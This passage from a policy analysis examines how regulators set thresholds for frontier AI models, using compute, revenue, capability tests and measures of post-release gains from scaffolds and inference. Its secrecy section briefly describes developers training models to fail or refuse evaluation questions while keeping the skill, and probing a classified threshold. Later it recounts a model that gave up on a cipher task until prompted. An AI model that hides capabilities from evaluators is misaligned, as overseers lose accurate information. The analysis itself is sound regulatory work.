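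They are less concerned about the opposite case, a large firm with a harmless model. A company that spends $2 billion on general-purpose AI but has released only a weak model would be subject to the law. If its main duty is to report twice a year, the unnecessary cost is small, and the reports might reveal a much stronger model in internal use. The cost would be much harder to justify if the law required a licence or months of testing for every release, so a regulator that imposes heavier duties has to choose its targets more precisely.

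A company-based rule covers the original developer of an open-weight model if that developer is large enough, but almost never covers the strangers who modify the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast it with medicine, where a drug does not usually become riskier after it ships. Open weights fit neither comparison well. They leave the maker's control, as a drug does, but other people can then make them more dangerous. Regulating the developer can improve its decision about releasing the weights, but can do little about later fine-tuning by others.

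### Anthropic's financial thresholds

The AI developer Anthropic (2026) proposed a narrower definition in its June *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and that have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue (adjusted for inflation) or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. A year earlier, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had suggested example thresholds of $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending.

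The following hypothetical companies show how this differs from Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule.

| Company | Largest training run | AI revenue | AI research spending | Anthropic | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a dangerous model | 2 × 10^24 | $10 million | $50 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Large firm with a weak model | 3 × 10^24 | $3 billion | $2 billion | Not covered | Covered |
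| Efficient laboratory | 3 × 10^25 | $200 million | $700 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Leading developer | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | $8 billion | Covered | Covered |
| Firm that fine-tunes open weights | 10^22 | $5 million | $2 million | Not covered | Not covered |

Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that meet both a compute test and a financial test. This exempts large firms with weak models, but also efficient laboratories whose models may be as capable as some of the leading developers' models. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the thresholds would cover only a small number of developers. This would spare start-ups the cost of compliance and let an agency concentrate its staff on a few companies. But revenue measures how well a company sells its models, which is at best an indirect sign of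 what they can do.

Anthropic anticipates part of this problem. It expects dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. It also proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

Under Anthropic's proposal, coverage would depend on the company, but some duties would be tied to its products. A covered developer would have to publish test results when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in a dangerous area, or one with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. A company could therefore have to publish new results after weakening its filters, even if the weights had not changed. Covered developers would also have to report malicious, unauthorised modification of their models' weights. An open licence normally authorises modification, so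 a stranger's fine-tune of open weights probably would not count.

A regulator can and probably should combine these types of designation. Designating companies works well for a developer's own changes and internal conduct, but the regulator also needs the power to designate an individual model or product when the danger comes from a small firm or an outsider.

| Kind of change | Object that suits it best | Who should answer | Main weakness |
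|---|---|---|---|
| Developer updates its own model | Family of versions, or company | Developer | A gradual gain may pass unnoticed |
| Outsider fine-tunes open weights | Modified model | Modifier, and developer for foreseeable misuse | Modifier may be impossible to find |
| Outsider adds a scaffold or tools | Product | Whoever builds or operates the product | Too many combinations to test |
| Developer weakens a safeguard on a hosted model | Product | Developer | Says little about the underlying capability |
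| Someone gives a product a high-risk purpose | Product | Whoever changes the purpose | General-purpose assistants have no approved version for comparison |
| Tester discovers a capability in released weights | Family of versions, including outsiders' copies | Developer, and modifiers for their own versions | Nobody can recall open weights |
| Developer's security or internal use becomes riskier | Company | Developer | Misses small firms |

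## Setting the test that brings a model under stricter rules

Once a regulator has chosen what to designate, it needs a test to decide which models or companies belong in the stricter class. The test can be based on a model's training compute, its evaluation results, its number of users, or expert judgement. The EU AI Act uses all four. The US government relies on a classified test of hacking ability, while California, New York and Illinois use compute and revenue.

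### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. They are assessed with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks.

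That definition is hard to apply directly, so the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties, unless it persuades the Commission that its model is an exception. Providers can usually predict whether a model will exceed the threshold, because they plan their computation before the main training run.

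The European Commission expects the threshold for "high-impact" capabilities to move as capabilities increase, so the class partly resembles that of the largest banks, which are scored relative to one another. Suppose a model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network. Two years later, the model is no longer among the most advanced, but it can still help the amateur. A relative threshold makes sense if the main danger comes from new capabilities that nobody has had time to prepare for, but it makes less sense if the hospital still runs the same software.

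Safeguards do not affect a model's classification. A provider may argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but the Commission will not exempt a capable model on the grounds that it refuses dangerous requests. Its classification therefore does not change when someone finds a way past its refusals.

### Which computation counts

Under the Commission's guidelines, providers should, as a general rule, count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples of what to count and what to leave out.

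| Computation | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and the provider's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other weights that the provider merges into the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Research that only teaches the staff something | No |
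| Training a parent model from which this one learns (distillation) | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during training | No |

Small details in this list can determine a model's class. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 operations on the main run, then has the model write 100 answers to each of many questions, using another 1.5 × 10^24. Training the model on the best ten answers to each question takes 10^24 more. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the developer could leave out the computation behind the 90 discarded answers to each question, the total would be 9.15 × 10^24, and the presumption would not apply.

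Distillation is a larger gap. A developer could train a parent model with 10^26 operations, then use its answers to train a smaller model, using 4 × 10^24 operations in total for the smaller model. The smaller model may gain much of the parent's capability, but its count includes only the 4 × 10^24.

Providers may also use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

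Whether training after release counts toward the threshold is less obvious. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to computation intended to improve a model "prior to deployment". But under the guidelines, a provider's later development counts as part of the same model, and providers below the threshold are to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life. On that reading, a provider that releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and uses another 2 × 10^24 on later updates has crossed the threshold and must notify the European Commission.

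Scaffolding and computation per answer almost certainly do not count, because neither is on the list and neither is training in the ordinary sense. If a provider lets its model think about a problem for an hour and then trains it on the answer, that hour counts as generating private training data, but the same hour does not count if a customer pays for it. The count for Wren, the hypothetical open-weight model, therefore stays close to its original 5 × 10^24.

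### What the Commission may consider beyond compute

The Commission's power to designate a model individually is meant to catch cases that the compute count misses. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters (weights)
- the quality or size of the training data
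- the amount of training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to
- reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The criterion on evaluations is the one that could bring Wren under the stricter rules. It lets the Commission consider tools and autonomy, and therefore at least some of what a scaffold adds. The criterion on reach would probably not apply, because people who download open weights don't have to register with anyone.

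Like the eleven considerations that FSOC must weigh, the seven criteria have no fixed weights. Another weakness of both is that somebody has to start a case. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel's members took office in June 2026 and in late November were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations and cyber risk.

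Officials now have better ways to find out what a model can do. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model for testing, and to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But the system still depends heavily on what providers report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build the capacity to check providers' compute figures and evaluation results.

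### Which way the threshold should move

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Under Article 51, it "shall" do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Article 52 allows it to amend the Annex XIII criteria in the same way.

By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The consolidated text of July 27 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

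People who agree that the number is out of date may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Training methods improve, so developers need less compute to reach any given capability. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the historical rate at a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months. If a capability costs *C*₀ operations today, then after *t* months it will cost about

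*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/16).

After four years, training a model to a capability that once took 10^25 operations takes about 1.25 × 10^24. A regulator that wants to keep covering models with that capability must cut the threshold to an eighth. But the largest developers also keep training with more compute, so singling out the most advanced models requires raising the threshold, and a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

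The Act's definition suggests raising the compute threshold. In a published set of answers, the European Commission says that any update would aim to keep singling out the most advanced models, and that it could introduce additional thresholds. Adding thresholds seems better than only raising the existing one. The Commission could use a rising compute threshold to identify the most advanced models, alongside a fixed capability test for dangers that remain when stronger models appear.

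One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the Commission's research centre, suggests a broader measure of capability that uses principal components analysis to reduce scores on a varied set of benchmarks to a few numbers. The technique identifies scores that rise and fall together. If models that do well at mathematics also tend to do well at coding and science questions, one number can summarise most of the difference between a strong model and a weak one.

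A general score of this kind would measure the frontier more directly than compute does, but it would be much less useful for finding a specialist model. Wren's fine-tune on hacking exercises might greatly improve its hacking and leave its average across 20 general benchmarks almost unchanged.

### The classified American test

The US executive order of June 2, 2026 instructs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities, and it sets no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency.

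A test of cyber capabilities measures danger more directly than training compute does. A model with exceptional hacking skills could qualify even if it took little compute to train, and a huge model might not qualify if its hacking skills were poor. But the test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone design a pathogen.

Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The government could presumably test a publicly available model without its developer's help, but the order would not then require the developer to do anything.

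Calling the framework "voluntary" is a little misleading, because the government has other ways to apply pressure. In June it placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, effectively taking them off the market, and worked with the company on security before they became available again. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that episode and describes an August 4 meeting where companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reviewed a draft of the framework. The White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology.

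### Secrecy against predictability

There are good reasons to keep at least part of a capability test secret. If developers know the questions, they can train a model to fail or refuse them while it keeps the underlying skill. If they know the score that triggers stricter rules, they can stop just below it, as some banks have stayed just below $10 billion in assets. A list of the hacking tasks that best identify a dangerous model might also help criminals.

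An unpublished threshold makes it harder for developers to plan ahead or dispute a result. MetLife won its case largely because FSOC had published guidance that a judge could compare with the council's decision. A developer that thinks the NSA has tested its model badly has no public standard to point to, and the order expressly creates no rights enforceable in court. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the threshold is too high, too low or varies between companies.

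Secrecy may not last. Suppose a developer saves 15 versions of a model during training, ranks them by hacking skill on its own tests and asks the government whether the middle one falls under the stricter rules. If the answer is yes, it asks about a weaker version, and if no, a stronger one. Four answers are enough to find where the line falls among the 15. The government could limit the number of requests, but the order is meant to encourage developers to come forward. Companies that see the draft framework also know more than rivals that don't.

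A regulator could publish the skills it tests, the tools and number of attempts it allows, its rule for turning results into a classification and the error rate it expects. It would keep the tasks themselves secret and replace them regularly. Examination boards similarly publish a syllabus and past papers but not next year's questions.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose a similar division of the results into unclassified ratings, findings that only the laboratory sees, and classified details of the capabilities. They want this settled before the first classified finding, because national-security designations tend to expand when nobody has defined them. Nguyen was formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, so this concern comes partly from an insider.

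The acceptable level of secrecy should depend on the consequences of the test result. As long as designation leads to 30 days of voluntary access, a mistaken designation does a developer fairly little harm. If passing the test became a condition of selling the model, a developer would need an independent reviewer with a security clearance to examine the evidence.

### Compute and revenue in three state laws

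California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers without individual designation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In a safety framework, a company explains how it will assess and control dangerous capabilities.

California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that anyone who has trained a model above this threshold, or started to, is a "frontier developer". Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have additional duties. A company with a very large model and little revenue therefore still has some obligations, but fewer. The efficient laboratory in the earlier example, whose largest run used 3 × 10^25 operations, would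 still not be covered by the law.

New York's legislature first passed a version of its act that based the test on compute spending. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, which addressed a gap in the EU's count. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's and adopted its $500 million revenue threshold. Illinois drew on both laws and was the first to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. The same paper notes that only a few companies and models may currently meet the compute and revenue thresholds.

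California explicitly counts the computation used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications a developer makes after the original training run. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later uses 2 × 10^25 more on updates, the model becomes a frontier model. Scaffolds and the computation used for each answer do not count. California's wording has no equivalent of the EU recital's phrase "prior to deployment". It also leaves some room to argue that a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has trained one itself, although few such companies would reach the revenue threshold.

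| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic approach | Compute, with extra duties above a revenue line | Close to California's after amendment | Compute and revenue, drawing on both earlier laws |
| Distinctive feature | Yearly recommendations on the definitions | Oversight office in the state's financial regulator | Third-party audits |

The duty to keep definitions current was partly a response to SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics had argued that without a way to bring in other measures, the bill risked covering routine development and missing smaller models with worrying capabilities. In comments on a draft of the California policy report, the legal think tank LawAI warned that legislators tend to leave out updating mechanisms unless somebody champions them.

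SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions. The department can't change them, so the legislature would have to pass another law. With efficiency doubling every 16 months, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start of a two-year delay would take only about 3.5 × 10^25 by the time the amendment passed.

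A crude test is acceptable in these laws because they mostly require companies to publish and report information. It would be harder to defend if every model that met it had to undergo months of testing before each release.

### Borrowing from FINRA

Several proposals in 2026 would have a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulate frontier AI. FINRA is a private organisation of US securities brokers. It writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and membership is compulsory.

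*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces how quickly the idea of a FINRA-style body for AI spread. Thomas proposed it in April, and Google published its own version in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for a regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC. Nguyen and colleagues write that under Google's proposal, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of deployment in the United States.

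Bessent chairs FSOC, but the plan follows FINRA, which works very differently. A broker has to join FINRA because of the business it does. Nobody has to find that the broker's collapse would endanger the country, so there is no equivalent of the dispute over MetLife. Thomas cites FSOC as an example of multi-agency committees that "have proved cumbersome".

His own membership test would require any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations to join, until a capability test could replace the compute figure. The government could also designate companies case by case if they were plainly structured to evade the rules. This power resembles the anti-evasion clause in Dodd-Frank more than FSOC's main power. It would not cover a start-up that built a dangerous model with 2 × 10^24 operations and wasn't trying to evade the rules.

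Thomas's plan has a separate process for open-weight models. The supervising agency would keep a registry of models that had passed its tests, and a company that deployed one would have to attest that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken safeguards or increase dangerous capabilities. This requirement would apply to the security company that modified Wren, if it deploys the model openly in the United States. A customer who adds only a scaffold, without fine-tuning the model, could truthfully make the same attestation.

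### Who should own the threshold

Thomas argues that the government supervisor should set the membership threshold and that the industry body should only advise. Membership determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so established companies would be tempted to set the threshold in their own favour. They could set it low to burden small competitors, set it high enough to deny a rival a vote, or redefine the measure so that their own next model was not covered.

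However, the companies know the technology best, and the SEC has no experience testing models for cyber or biological threats. Thomas would deal with this by building the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing and standards group in the Commerce Department. Nguyen and colleagues would go further in separating industry money from standards. Companies could pay for shared testing infrastructure, but only non-industry money could fund the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean.

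Thomas expects any government supervisor to follow the party in power. FSOC has revised its guidance after changes of administration, and an AI threshold could shift in the same way.

| Regime | Who can change the test | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| US executive order | NSA director | Classified decision after consulting other officials |
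| California SB 53 | State legislature | New law, after yearly recommendations |
| Thomas's proposal | Government supervisor | Own decision, with the industry body's advice |

A regulator with the power to change a threshold may not use it, as the EU shows. California has a fixed date for reviewing its definitions, but the reviewers can't act on their findings. A better rule would give one public agency the power to change the threshold, require a decision every year, and make the agency publish its reasons even when it keeps the threshold unchanged. Courts and companies could then see whether a change followed from new evidence or from a new administration. The NSA's process might be the fastest of the four, but outsiders would not know that anything had changed.

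### Choosing among the tests

No single measure does well on cost, accuracy, speed and resistance to gaming.

| Test | Cost | Accuracy | Speed | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low | Rough, and worse as efficiency and scaffolding improve | Available before training ends | Large runs are hard to hide, but developers can stop below the line or distil |
| Capability test | High | Good for the skills and conditions tested | Needs a working model | Good while tasks stay secret |
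| Reach | Low | Shows how far harm could spread, not what a model can do | Mostly available after release | Poor if a firm can sell through resellers |
| Expert judgement | High for each case | Can take account of unusual facts, but varies with the experts | Often slow | No number to aim at, but open to lobbying |

Compute remains the best starting point. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it correlates with capability and risk, is quantifiable, can be measured early and can be checked by outsiders. But Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a separate study for the Commission's research centre, examine the difficulty of verifying both the training runs that developers declare and those they don't. Compute also provides very little information about what has happened to a model since its release.

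Of the four tests, only a capability test could directly detect what Wren's scaffold added, but it is expensive, and a poorly designed one can miss a capability. Reach is a useful additional test because a fault in a model with 50 million users matters more than the same fault in one with 500. It isn't enough alone, since a single criminal with the right model can do serious damage. Expert judgement works best for the few cases that numerical tests classify badly. It would be a slow way to sort hundreds of models, given that FSOC needed 17 months for one insurer.

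A regulator should use compute to select models for testing, but should not rely on it alone. Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and that a thorough evaluation costs $200,000. Testing every model would cost $200 million. If 50 models exceed the compute threshold, including nine of the dangerous ones, testing only those costs $10 million and misses one dangerous model. A few years later, training methods have improved, and four of the ten dangerous models released each year fall below the threshold. The regulator still spends $10 million but now misses those four.

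The regulator could add a short automated test for the other 950 models at $3,000 each, or $2.85 million in total. If that test picks out 20 models for thorough evaluation, including the four dangerous ones, the whole programme costs $16.85 million. The short test would sometimes be wrong, but a false alarm would lead only to a thorough evaluation, which would cost $200,000 and take some of the developer's time. A flag from FSOC's 2012 screen likewise led only to closer review. The regulator would keep expert designation for models that both tests missed, and would impose the strictest duties only after a thorough evaluation or a reasoned decision.

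## Measuring how far a released model's capabilities have moved

A model's recorded training compute hardly changes after release, even if people get much better at using the model. A regulator could report the change in its test scores instead, but ten points on a mathematics test is not the same amount of progress as ten points on a hacking test. Compute-equivalent gain puts such changes on a common scale. It is the factor by which the original model's training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement.

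### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and three co-authors introduced the measure in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model efficiently with compute *C* and record its score.
2. Add the enhancement and record the new score.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model of the same family would need to reach the new score without the enhancement.
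4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on a hacking test for models in that family. A new scaffold raises the model's score from 30 to 37. Seven points correspond to about five times as much compute (10^0.7), so on this test the model performs like one trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. That is four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the model's recorded training compute is still below the threshold.

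Davidson and his co-authors searched published results on a range of enhancements for cases where a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one. They ran no new experiments. One such model, Toolformer, had been fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those questions was therefore more than 20-fold.

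| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | None on translation, over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several tests, less on others | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
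| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | None on many language tests, over 3,900 at following instructions | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above five. Davidson and colleagues were not highly confident in any single estimate, and many of their figures are lower bounds. A gain of five from a calculator is also less useful than five times more training, which improves a model at almost everything. The measure doesn't work when the plain model cannot do the task at all. Without a connection to laboratory equipment, a language model can't synthesise a chemical however long its developer trains it, so the gain from adding the connection has no meaningful value.

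The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarized these findings for policymakers, describing the enhancements as generally using less than 1% of the original training compute and improving capabilities about as much as five times more training would. This is reasonable for a typical case, but a regulator that applied a factor of five to every model would badly misjudge many of them.

### Later estimates and their error

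Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. In August 2025, the institute Epoch AI estimated the gain from this training in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. Its researchers fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely reasoning counterpart. On a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times as much, with a central value of around 10, while the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

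Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which models share a base model. In the one model family where the researchers could separate the causes of the gain, about half came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. Users of a released model can often control how long it thinks.

The gain can also depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain as a function *f*(*C*), where a new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) operations to match the old method's performance with *C* operations. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the paper's comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design found a gain of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. This example concerns the original training, but it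 suggests that a multiplier measured for an enhancement on a small model may not apply to a large one.

Small errors in a score become large errors in the compute-equivalent gain. If the 7-point rise in the earlier example has a margin of error of 4 points, the true rise may be from 3 to 11 points. The gain is then between 2 and 12.6, and the equivalent training compute between 1.6 × 10^25 and 10^26. The measure is therefore too imprecise for a legal threshold, but a regulator can still use it to decide which kinds of enhancement to test first and to explain why a cheap change to a model may matter.

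### The same weights with a different scaffold

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3.6 with two configurations of its scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model repairs faults in real software. The weights and tools stayed the same, and the model could take in only 20,480 tokens at once. The first configuration kept the whole history of the work in view until it ran out of room. The second shortened old results and intervened when the model kept repeating a failed command. The model completely solved 43 tasks (25%) with the first configuration and 72 (43%) with the second.

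The difference almost disappeared when Lewis gave the model a context window of 262,144 tokens, which suggests the better scaffold had mostly compensated for a smaller window. Compensating for this limit still matters for open-weight models, because people who run them on modest computers may face it too.

Swapping one good scaffold for another usually does much less. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three established scaffolds and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. The exceptions included OpenCode, a scaffold that finished 14 points ahead of one rival with a DeepSeek model, but 8 to 9 points behind both rivals with a Qwen model on a larger set of tasks. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive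 releases of one scaffold, which found no significant improvement in the score. A regulator therefore has little reason to treat every scaffold update as a new capability.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues seem to disagree with Liu and Han. Using public results for 18 models, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than the models did. In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. But they mostly compared specialist scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold, while Liu and Han compared three mature products by success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found both patterns in one experiment. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, while the number of tokens per solved task differed 40-fold. Risk assessments should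 include cost, since many more people can afford an attack that costs $100 than one that costs $10,000.

A released model can also become more capable because a different model has improved. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for the small model GPT-5.4-mini, and these helped it much more than the scaffolds it wrote for itself. Someone could do the same for Wren, the hypothetical open-weight model, using a model that did not exist when Wren was released. However, the best scaffolds in the paper exploited patterns in the test questions, so part of the gain would probably not carry over to real work.

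Testing changes to a model separately can miss their combined effect. *Humains-Junior* (2025) reports the factual accuracy of a small model on 500 questions, with and without fine-tuning and a scaffold that directs its reasoning.

| | No scaffold | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.0% | 72.7% |

Fine-tuning alone added nothing, and the scaffold alone added 3.5 points, which could have been chance. Together they added 17.7 points. If Wren's April fine-tune and May scaffold interacted in this way, a regulator that tested each on its own would conclude that neither mattered.

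### More computation per answer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured what happens when a model can use more tokens on each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow. They let the models answer each task more than once and summarised a model's earlier work on the task when space ran short.

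| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
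| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The first two averages are very uncertain, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. In the table, more computation seems to barely help on the two software tests, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the same tests when the budget grows from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both results can be right, because most of the improvement comes before the budget reaches the levels in the table. A reported gain is therefore hard to interpret without the starting budget.

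Half of the attempts came with feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this feedback raised the average gain from 8.3 points to 15.5. An ordinary user with a hard question doesn't get such feedback, but a hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, so it is realistic to include feedback in a hacking test.

Models do much better at hacking tasks when they have a larger token budget. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most advanced models, AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The estimated trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of it. If a law fixed the test budget at 2.5 million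 tokens, tests would probably understate the hacking ability of each new generation of models by more than the last.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A criminal could easily afford an attempt at the higher limit, which cost around $10 on average and never more than $60.

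AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If its success rate rose by the same number of percentage points with each doubling of tokens, it would succeed 17.5% of the time with 10 million tokens and about 23% with 20 million. If the stricter class began at 20%, the model's classification would depend on which of those two token budgets evaluators chose.

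### The HAWK attack

Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK, a candidate US standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge, had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key strength. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. No software in use was at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK.

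Several copies of the model worked together, using mathematical software and published research. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One copy dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible, but a second copy then found a way to use it. A test that allowed only one attempt might have ended when the first copy dismissed the idea.

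The project cost about 10,000 times as much as AISI's average attempt at a hacking task, so a routine release test would almost certainly have missed the capability. Anthropic mentions no change to the model's weights. In the terms used earlier, the researchers discovered a capability the model already had when given a suitable scaffold.

Another project at Anthropic shows how easily weak elicitation can look like inability. A researcher asked the same model to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first the model made no serious attempt, treating any improvement as impossible, and a tester who stopped there would have recorded a failure. The researcher told it that models tend to give up on this problem, and it rewrote its scaffold to search for new ideas. After a few more prompts and about a billion tokens of output, it had produced an attack 200 to 800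 times faster than the best earlier one of its kind.

Anthropic chose to publish these successes as its strongest, so we can't tell from them how often spending another $100,000 would produce a comparable result. Its work on some other ciphers produced only limited improvements. Checking such work is also slow, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES method was correct. A regulator can't run a hundred tests of this kind, but it can record each known case in a model's profile, with its date, conditions and cost, as proof that the model has done it at least once.

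### Why one score misleads

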